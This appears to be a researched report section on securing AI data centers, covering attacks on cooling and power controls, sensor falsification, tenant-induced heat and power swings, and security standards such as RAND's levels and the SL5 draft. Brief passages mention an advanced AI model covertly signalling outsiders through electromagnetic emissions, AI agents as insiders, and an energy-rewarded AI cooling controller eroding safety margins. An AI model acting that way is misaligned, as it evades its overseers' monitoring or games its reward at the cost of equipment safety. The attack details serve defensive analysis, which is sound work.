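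TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* reports 6,300 internet-connected control devices within a kilometer of 1,063 US data centers, which suggests much more direct exposure, but the device locations are imprecise. They come from internet providers' registration records, which often place a whole block of addresses in the city center. Fifteen map points account for 92 percent of the devices, and many of those devices may be in offices miles from any data center.

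O'Brien counted 88 newly published flaws in the products of four OT makers over nine months, compared with 78 over the previous twelve months. The monthly rate rose by 50 percent, although this may only be because more people were looking for flaws.

### Breaking into the controls

Claroty also found flaws in the Trane Tracer SC+, a widely used cooling controller, and in the network cards of Vertiv UPS units. According to Facilities Dive, an attacker without a password could disrupt chillers and power management. A CISA advisory rates one of the Vertiv flaws 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Trane and Vertiv have released updates.

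*Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022) describes an experiment on how a building would respond to an attack, using a testbed that combines real equipment with simulation. The attack raised the supply-air setpoint to 35 °C for one hour. The room warmed from 24 to about 27 °C and took three more hours to return to normal. A hall full of servers would heat up much faster. *Leveraging Operational Technology and the Internet of Things to Attack Smart Buildings* (2019) predicts that raising a data center's setpoints would be more likely to trigger a safety shutdown than to damage the equipment.

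Attackers have already targeted cooling systems outside data centers. *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks* (Matishak, 2026) reports that hackers remotely raised the temperature of refrigerators at hundreds of European supermarkets. Someone also tampered with cooling controls at three French blood banks. At an Israeli food plant, an attack broke the freezers' compressors and stopped work for more than a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad (*A new cold war*, NPR, 2026). The head of the firm that investigated the attack blames Iranian military hackers.

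There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker shutting down a data center through its cooling or power controls. The closest is an April 2026 claim by Vecert, a threat-intelligence company, that the Russian group Killnet had attacked a French data center and the backup-power supplier Alpha Technologies, and had stolen energy and monitoring data. Killnet claimed access to 120,000 uninterruptible power supplies. Claroty calls Killnet's control of these units "alleged" and describes no outage.

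The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. Operators rarely publish incident reports, and a setpoint changed by an attacker can look like an ordinary mistake unless somebody checks the controller's logs.

### Falsifying a sensor

*Trick or Heat?* (2019) showed that electromagnetic interference from outside can change a temperature sensor's readings. The sensor's amplifier turned the interference into a steady voltage, which the control system read as a different temperature. In tests, several real control systems acted on the false readings without raising a temperature alarm.

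An attacker could also tamper with a temperature sensor before it is installed. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes a hidden circuit that, once triggered by a light signal, makes a sensor report falsely low temperatures until someone resets the sensor. The researchers used the circuit to keep a heating system running. In a data center, a falsely low reading would make the controller reduce cooling, and no network defense would prevent this.

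The error in a false sensor reading can be too small to notice. *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) simulated a room sensor stuck at 22.005 °C when the setpoint was 22 °C. A controller that adds cooling until the reading falls would never stop adding it, which wastes energy. If the reading were stuck just below the setpoint, the controller could gradually remove the cooling.

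### Checking the readings against physics

Operators can detect many false readings by checking whether the heat adds up:

heat removed = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Suppose a rack's power meter shows 120 kilowatts, and the sensors show 2 kilograms of water a second entering at 35 °C and leaving at 40 °C. Water's heat capacity is about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so the water is apparently removing 2 × 4.2 × 5 = 42 kilowatts, which leaves 78 kilowatts unaccounted for. If the flow reading is right, the water must be leaving at about 49 °C. If the temperatures are right, the flow must be 5.7 kilograms a second, probably more than the pump can deliver. The operator should assume that the rack is overheating until someone finds the faulty instrument.

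The check can't detect slightly falsified readings. If each temperature sensor is accurate to half a degree and the flow meter to 5 percent, the heat calculated from untampered readings can be off by about 12 percent, or 14 kilowatts. The operator also has to wait a little after the load changes before running the check, because the metal and water absorb some heat before the outlet temperature settles.

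*BALLAST* (2026) combines a learned model of an industrial plant with this kind of check, applied to the balance of mass instead of heat. An attacker who slowly corrupts the model's training data can train it to treat the false readings as normal, so the model is not enough on its own. The combined defense reduced the success rate of such attacks from 78.5 to 12.1 percent. These figures cannot be simple counts, because the paper reports 100 trials of each attack, which should give whole percentages.

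*BALLAST* does not protect against an attacker who changes the readings and the command logs together so that the balance still holds. The paper excludes this case on the grounds that it requires deep access to the plant's records and control logic. But *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites work on water networks by Albustami and Taha, who found that consistent false readings can persist for long periods and require only local knowledge of the sensors. A data center can make this attack harder by comparing the cooling sensors with electricity meters on a different network, so that the attacker would have to falsify both.

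### Tenants who add hidden heat

Comparing heat with electricity also reveals when a tenant is using batteries to hide how much heat its servers produce. In a colocation data center, tenants bring their own servers, and the operator usually estimates their heat output from their electricity meters. *Heat Behind the Meter*, by Shao, Islam and Ren, describes a tenant whose servers contain batteries. The batteries charge unobtrusively and later discharge while the servers run at full power, so a server might produce 300 watts of heat while the meter shows 200.

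The team tested the idea on a prototype and simulated a year at a small 8-kilowatt site. A tenant renting 10 percent of the capacity could cause thermal emergencies, when all tenants must reduce their load, for more than 3 percent of the year, or about 11 days. At a 100-megawatt site, the same share would mean renting 10 megawatts, so the attack is realistic mainly at small sites. Shao and colleagues say that operators can detect it fairly easily by measuring airflow and outlet temperature to determine the actual heat.

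Tenants can also overheat a site with ordinary computing. Gao, Xu and colleagues warn in *Reduced Cooling Redundancy* that data centers kept warm to save energy are more vulnerable because they have less spare cooling.

### Tenants who create power swings

A tenant could deliberately cause the power swings that training jobs already cause by accident. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who rents many machines under false names and synchronizes inefficient training jobs, each of which looks legitimate. With permission, the team made part of a top-20 supercomputer alternate between high and low load once a second. The voltage at a laboratory a kilometer away, on the same substation, rose and fell by 0.2 volts in the same rhythm. This was harmless, but it showed that the effect can spread beyond the building.

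Large swings in power demand may not require an attacker. In the team's model of a shared data center, the site's demand swung by 29 percent of its average when three large jobs had similar rhythms, compared with 12 percent when many jobs had widely different rhythms.

The team then connected 20 real servers to a simulation of the Saudi grid and scaled up their 9 kilowatts to represent a one-gigawatt site. In the worst case, where the attacker controlled every server, the software identified the irregular jobs within one cycle and delayed some of them so that their peaks no longer coincided, which reduced the swings by 84 percent. The software cannot distinguish an attacker from a careless customer and does not need to. However, it must be able to pause customers' jobs, which a provider that rents out whole servers may be unable to do. Energy storage or a power floor in the GPU smooths deliberate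 swings just as well as accidental ones.

In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) study much faster power swings, up to thousands a second. They tested GPUs and solar inverters separately and simulated a one-megawatt local grid that gets 90 percent of its power from sources such as solar panels. The simulated grid became unstable when 1,000 GPUs varied their power use perfectly in sync. Alexakis and colleagues object that a data center's own power equipment absorbs most swings this fast, so they are unlikely to travel far. This objection is convincing for a large site with a conventional grid connection, but less so for a small site with its own solar power.

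### Limiting who can reach the controls

O'Brien considers complete isolation of OT impractical because operators need its data elsewhere. He recommends putting OT on a separate network, with a gateway that inspects all traffic in and out. The gateway can let readings out freely but allow in only a few kinds of command.

A one-way data link is stricter. It can be an optical fiber with only a transmitter at the OT end and only a receiver at the other, so no data can travel back. The operator can then send temperatures to an outside analysis service without giving that service a way into the OT network. But nobody can repair or adjust the plant through such a link, and it does not stop a contractor from plugging an infected laptop into the network.

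Past attacks have come through contractors and former staff. The breach of the retailer Target involved an outside cooling contractor (Korolov, 2018, *Data Center Infrastructure, the Often-Overlooked Security Risk*). In the Netherlands, a former employee logged in from Norway with an old password and shut down a supermarket's cooling system for medicines. Operators can keep vendor accounts disabled, enable one for a named person and a specific job, record the session and disable the account afterward. Many old controllers do not support a second login factor, so the remote-access gateway has to require one.

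Signed updates protect controllers as they do server firmware, but they do not stop an intruder from sending a harmful setpoint in a valid command. Newer protocol versions, such as BACnet/SC, address this by verifying the sender. Some controllers are too old to support signed updates or the newer protocols and must be replaced or placed behind their own gateway.

### Trips that no software can override

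A hard-wired trip is a switch that cuts power to the racks when the temperature or coolant flow passes a fixed limit. A wire connects it directly to the circuit breaker, so an intruder on the network cannot disable it. It needs its own sensor, because a false reading from a shared sensor would affect both the trip and the controller. Liquid-cooled racks can overheat within seconds of losing flow, so they need a trip that responds to flow as well as temperature.

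A common way to prevent false trips, which would shut down healthy racks, is to install three temperature sensors and trip only when at least two read "too hot". If each sensor gives that reading wrongly 0.1 percent of the time, a single sensor would keep the racks off for 8.8 hours a year. With three sensors, at least two would be wrong at once for less than two minutes a year, if their faults are independent. Interference or a tampered batch of sensors could affect all three, so they should come from different makers and sit in different places.

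An automatic shutdown protects the equipment but still causes an outage, which may be all the attacker wanted. Giving each row of racks its own automatic shutdown keeps the outage small.

### Running the plant by hand

After a trip, staff need a way to restart cooling without the compromised controls. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) reviewed 30 attacks on water plants and found that none had contaminated the supply, largely because operators could switch to manual control. In 2023, attackers disabled a controller that regulated water pressure in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff kept the system running by hand.

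Data centers have less time than water plants to switch to manual operation. When Google's staff in the Netherlands restarted their pumps by hand, the cooling had already been off for more than four hours. In a liquid-cooled hall, manual operation can shorten an outage but cannot prevent one. Staff should practice manual operation with the building management system disconnected, because they could not trust its screens during an attack.

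### AI-run cooling

An AI controller can save energy by adjusting the cooling plant before conditions change. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes systems that use forecasts of weather and computing load to choose water temperatures, flow rates and which machines to run. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) reports that a controller in a large commercial data center learned to run fans and water flow safely and cost-efficiently by making random changes within safe limits. Cooling uses 5 to 30 percent of a site's electricity, so cutting this by a fifth would save 1 to 6 percent of the total.

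To do this, the AI needs permission to change setpoints and to start and stop equipment. Some designs also let it decide where computing jobs run, so one bad decision could affect both the cooling and the jobs. The AI does not need permission to change alarm limits, disable trips, install firmware or override staff who have switched to manual control.

The safest arrangement is for the AI to send requests to an ordinary controller that enforces fixed limits. If the AI requests 50 °C water for racks that accept at most 45 °C, the controller rejects the request. In Sunkara's simulated design, a layer beneath the predictive controller limits how fast the flow can change, because sudden changes can damage the pipes. If the AI stops responding, the controller should return to high flow and cool water. These limits matter even without an attacker, since an AI that is rewarded for saving energy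 will tend to run the plant warm and use up the margin that protects the chips when a pump fails.

### NIST's separate work on OT

Guo and Tomlinson give no date for the separate initiative that will cover OT. Public comments on their draft closed on 25 September 2026. A July workshop at NIST (2026) included a session on OT, construction and physical security, with a talk on AI agents that manage computing and liquid cooling together. NIST is also revising its general guide to OT security and has promised a draft for comment later in 2026. It has a separate project to write security guidance for building systems. The guide and the project both cover far more than data centers, so operators will still have to work out for themselves what to do about racks that overheat in seconds.

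## Threat analyses and security standards for AI data centers

A data center's security also depends on who works there, who built it and where its parts came from. Too few attacks through staff or suppliers have been made public to calculate a rate, so standards writers rely on expert threat analysis. The main standards are still drafts, and companies follow them voluntarily.

### How a threat analysis works

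An analysis of how someone might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could go like this:

1. List the assets. The weights are in the accelerators' memory, in checkpoints and in backups.
2. List the attackers, such as a criminal gang, a disloyal employee or a foreign intelligence agency, and what each can afford.
3. List the routes. An attacker might break into the storage network, bribe an administrator or take a drive that a technician removed for repair.
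4. List the controls on each route, such as encrypting the drive.
5. Judge which attackers could still get through, and start with the weakest control.

Analysts can settle most of the first four steps with facts, but the fifth is a matter of opinion. They may also miss an attack route. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) recommend starting from the losses an operator must prevent and using them to guide the design before choosing controls. For example, if no removable drive ever holds readable weights, it matters less how a thief might get a drive out of the building.

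### RAND's five security levels

Most of the recent work uses a scale of security levels (SLs) from *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research institute RAND. Each level describes the strongest attack that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
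| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3, and again between SL4 and SL5. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The estimate was informal because companies do not publish their levels.

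Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that aims to make SL5 achievable for AI companies by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), adds rules to NIST's general catalog of security controls. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. RAND is working on the middle security levels and presented a standard for SL3 at NIST's July workshop.

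### Secure work areas

The SL5 draft adapts the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle classified information. Any equipment with network access to the protected models, even a researcher's computer in a distant office, must be in a "Red Zone".

A Red Zone is a complete enclosure that blocks sound and radio signals. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video conferencing. Everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors that admit only authorized people. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on whether the secrets are locked away.

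The radio shielding is there because electronics give off faint signals that can reveal what they are processing. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary these signals to communicate with someone outside. At the July workshop, the SL5 project presented AI705, another set of rules, which adapts the government standard for secure rooms to AI data centers.

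Such an enclosure is harder to build because large cooling pipes have to pass through the walls without leaving a gap. The draft leaves open how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. Sharing them is cheaper, but one failure could then stop several zones.

### How the main analyses differ

Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST has the longest list of threats, with fourteen entries:

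- **Equipment:** tampering in the supply chain, altered firmware and flaws in accelerators.
- **People and customers:** insiders, tenants who share hardware, and programs that escape from virtual machines or containers.
- **Requests to the model:** malicious prompts and floods of expensive queries.
- **Data:** theft or poisoning of training data, and the difficulty of proving that the operator has followed privacy law.
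- **Scale and change:** constant hardware failures, silent data corruption, links between distant sites, and new attacks that use AI.

They count AI agents as possible insiders because the agents act on their own inside the system. They do not rank the fourteen by likelihood. Their remedies include continuous monitoring, checks on every user and device, and human approval before a new model goes into service.

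*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on input from 21 experts. It focuses on problems that are specific to AI hardware, need a state's resources to exploit, or fall between the responsibilities of several suppliers. Its three priorities are signals that leak from chips, tampering with equipment before installation (including cables, cooling and power systems), and the removal of model weights from the data center.

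In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a training site. It found that the standards do not treat checkpoints as critical assets and that the fast networks between accelerators have no points where an operator could inspect traffic.

| Document | Scope | What it leaves out | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
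| Guo and Tomlinson | Computers, storage and networks | Detailed rules for buildings, cooling and power controls, suppliers and staff | Draft guidance, voluntary for companies |
| IAPS | Planning, building and running AI data centers | Decisions about developing and deploying models | None, recommendations to governments |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Training sites with one owner and one tenant | Shared sites and serving users | None, recommendations |
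| Thiergart and colleagues | The most sensitive systems at leading AI companies | Maintenance, and defenses aimed specifically at AI models that act against their developers | Voluntary draft |

A voluntary standard can become binding if a law or contract requires it. A government could, for example, buy AI services only from data centers that meet SL3.

The four analyses agree on a good deal. Three recommend more protection against leaking signals, and all four identify firmware as a concern. But their conclusions are not independent, because the experts read one another's work. The SL5 project built on RAND's report, and both groups spoke at NIST's workshop.

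Expert agreement also does not measure how much a control reduces risk. All 21 of IAPS's experts could agree that a control helps without knowing whether it prevents half of all thefts or one in fifty. To measure that, researchers would need to compare break-ins at sites with and without the control, and nobody has published such a comparison for AI data centers.

### Vetting staff

The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office work to direct custody of the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest.

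Staff obligations also increase with the level. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth must accept restrictions after they leave.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to stop a top-priority state operation, because a private company cannot search government records. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. Government clearances have drawbacks too. Thiergart considers them too slow for the industry, and many of its technical staff are not US citizens.

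### The recording device at OpenAI

An insider can act at any time between vetting checks, which happen every year or so. On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The company had found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded the engineer near the room about six times that month, although he had no permission to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television.

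The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* from 凤凰网 (2026). The only charge, intercepting spoken communications, carries up to five years in prison. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defense wrote in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, and the government has asked the court to reverse that decision, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

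OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But a microphone could pick up research ideas, which Thiergart considers much harder to protect than weights because an idea may fit in a few lines of code. A ban on microphones would not stop somebody willing to break it, but a lock that opened only for authorized people might have kept an unauthorized employee out of the room, and regular searches would limit how long a hidden device could record.

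### Two-person access, visitors and contractors

Two-person access is meant to stop a disloyal or blackmailed employee from acting alone. Under the SL5 draft, at least two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Critical operations on the weights also need two approvals, one from an employee at the highest sensitivity level. The company can enforce the two approvals by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone.

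If one employee in 1,000 secretly works for a foreign agency and managers pair employees at random for two-person access, both members of a pair will be disloyal about once in a million pairs. But the agency may recruit two colleagues who work together, which would defeat the two-person rule. NIST's catalog of controls suggests rotating the pairs to make this harder. Two-person access is also expensive, because staffing one post day and night takes about five employees and staffing two takes ten.

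Anyone without the highest clearance, including a supplier's repair technician, needs a cleared escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what the visitor does. At least one escort should know the equipment well enough to tell a normal repair from a malicious one.

### Security during construction

Builders can install microphones, cameras or extra cables before a data center contains anything to guard. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group for security companies, therefore recommends involving security staff before an operator buys land or signs a lease. In an earlier report, the Security Industry Association (2025) said that many data centers spend 5 percent or less of their construction budget on physical protection, and that some large companies spend less than 1 percent. Its members would profit from bigger security budgets, so the figures need independent confirmation.

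Operators often open one hall while builders are still working on the next, which puts running servers beside a construction site. A solid temporary wall and a separate entrance for the builders would reduce the danger. Waiting until all construction is finished would be safer but could leave a hall full of expensive accelerators idle for months.

### Checking suppliers and components

The SL5 draft tells operators to keep a list of suppliers, assess them continuously and pass the security requirements on to subcontractors. Under the draft, inspectors examine critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before the parts are used, and operators test a sample of accelerators to confirm, for example, that they reject unsigned firmware.

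Testing a sample of chips works well for finding a flaw that affects every chip, but poorly for finding a few altered ones. If someone has tampered with one chip in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10 percent chance of including an altered chip. The operator would have to test about 3,000 chips for a 95 percent chance, and the tests might still miss the alteration.

For links between sites, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. But the link then fails if either device fails. If each is available 99.9 percent of the time, the pair is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 for a single device. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to add backups safely.

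IAPS recommends moving the supply of key components away from China. Thiergart argues that there isn't time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States, so other controls have to compensate. IAPS acknowledges that attackers may tamper with products made outside China too, so inspections are still needed.

### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights are easier to protect than ideas in one respect, because they are so large that limiting the rate of outgoing data slows their theft. The SL5 draft calls for isolating the systems that use weights in "weight enclaves" and using hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Even an attacker who controlled every computer inside an enclave could not exceed that limit.

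An attacker could copy a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 2 terabytes, in 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Limiting the link to 1 megabit per second would increase that to 185 days. The slower link could still carry about 20,000 words a second, enough for many researchers but not for a large public service. An attacker who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only 46 days, so operators need to account for compression when they set the limit and watch for unusual traffic.

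The same limit makes disaster recovery harder. At 1 megabit per second, sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint to a remote site would take about three and a half years. Under the SL5 draft, operators would instead carry such data on encrypted drives. If they delivered drives weekly, an attack or fire that destroyed the site could erase up to a week of training. The limit may also make it impossible to train one model at several sites, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge.

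### Independent tests and incident reports

Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief certifies its secure rooms, though Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether this gives meaningful assurance. An outside auditor has less reason to overlook a problem, but Guo and Tomlinson point out that a traditional audit records only one moment, while AI systems change constantly. They want automatic, continuous records that an auditor can check.

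Outside testers can also try to break in. NIST's catalog of controls, which the SL5 draft adopts, calls for regular tests of whether data can leave the system. Failed attempts are limited evidence that a system is secure. If ten similar attempts all fail, the true success rate for such attempts could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A foreign agency may also be more skilled than the testers and have years to prepare.

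Reports of real incidents would provide better evidence, but most AI companies do not have to file them, according to IAPS. After a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker had acted alone and had no link to a foreign government. IAPS recommends that companies and governments share reports of breaches and near misses. It suggests including AI data centers in planned US rules on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

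The reports would also need common definitions. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that there is no shared vocabulary for events such as tampering with a checkpoint. Without one, two companies could report the same attack under different names, and nobody could reliably calculate how often such attacks occur.

### When security conflicts with repair

Operators can't keep people away from the servers in an AI data center because the hardware fails too often. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, technicians might have to open about nine servers a day, and each repair is a chance to install a device that taps the server's memory.

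Remote repair reduces site visits, but anyone who breaks into the management network can control every server. Replacement parts can arrive with hidden changes, and a drive returned to its maker can still contain a checkpoint. The first SL5 draft has no section on maintenance, so operators would have to take maintenance rules from NIST's general catalog.

Escorting the technicians is affordable. If each of the nine repairs takes two hours and requires two cleared escorts, the site needs about seven full-time escorts. Finding enough people who can pass the vetting may be harder, because more than half of data center operators already have trouble hiring.

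For most faults, a better solution is to continue training on spare servers and have technicians repair all the broken ones in one supervised visit a week. By the end of the week, 63 servers would be awaiting repair. On average, about 32 would be out of service, or 0.25 percent of the cluster if each server holds eight GPUs. At a site that cost as much as Microsoft's in Atlanta, that idle capacity would be worth about $12 million a year.

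| Method | Security benefit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| One repair visit a week | Far fewer entries, all under close supervision | Needs more spare servers |
| Remote repair from inside the site only | Suppliers cannot log in from outside | Their experts have to travel |
| Inspected spare parts kept on site | No rushed deliveries | Inspection can miss tampering |
| Destroying failed drives | No data leaves with them | The maker cannot study the fault |
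| Coolant pumps outside the secure area | Pump technicians do not need to enter | Leaks inside still need urgent access |

Coolant leaks are the main reason for visits outside the weekly schedule. The industry rate is three to five leaks a year per 100 racks, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 72-GPU racks would have roughly one a week. Automatic valves can isolate a small leak until an escorted team arrives, but the operator also needs a security-cleared cooling technician on every shift.

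The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint, the copy an operator needs to restart training, is also a complete model that a thief can steal. Encryption reduces this danger, but losing the key would make every backup useless. The operator should keep a spare key at another site, split among several people.

Repair and security can also conflict after a suspected break-in. Investigators want to stop the cluster and preserve evidence, while the operator wants it running again. A two-day shutdown at the Atlanta site would cost about $26 million. Operators should decide in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown and who can order one, because a manager with a deadline may be tempted to restart too soon.

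### Whether standards should be mandatory

The main argument for mandatory standards is that companies bear only part of the harm when a model is stolen. The stolen model could help a hostile government or harm people who never dealt with the company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society. If only one company paid for SL5, it would be at a disadvantage against its competitors. IAPS also argues that operators should include security from the start, because adding it to a finished building is harder and more expensive.

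Cost and delay are the most practical objections. Shielded rooms, duplicate staff and isolated networks are expensive, and special chip features take years to develop. Thiergart warns that dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would slow research too much. She suggests rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. It isn't clear whether a company could keep serving users at SL5, so a general requirement is hard to justify.

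A certificate could also give false assurance. Operators might meet every requirement but neglect a threat the standard omits, and governments might trust a site because it had passed. IAPS itself notes that foreign attackers often breach high-security government systems despite their strict rules.

These objections are strong against making the first SL5 draft compulsory, since basic questions about vetting, data limits and certification are still open. They are weaker against a requirement to report incidents and follow established practices such as isolating management networks and encrypting checkpoints. Those measures cost much less, and incident reports would help regulators decide which of the more expensive measures to require.
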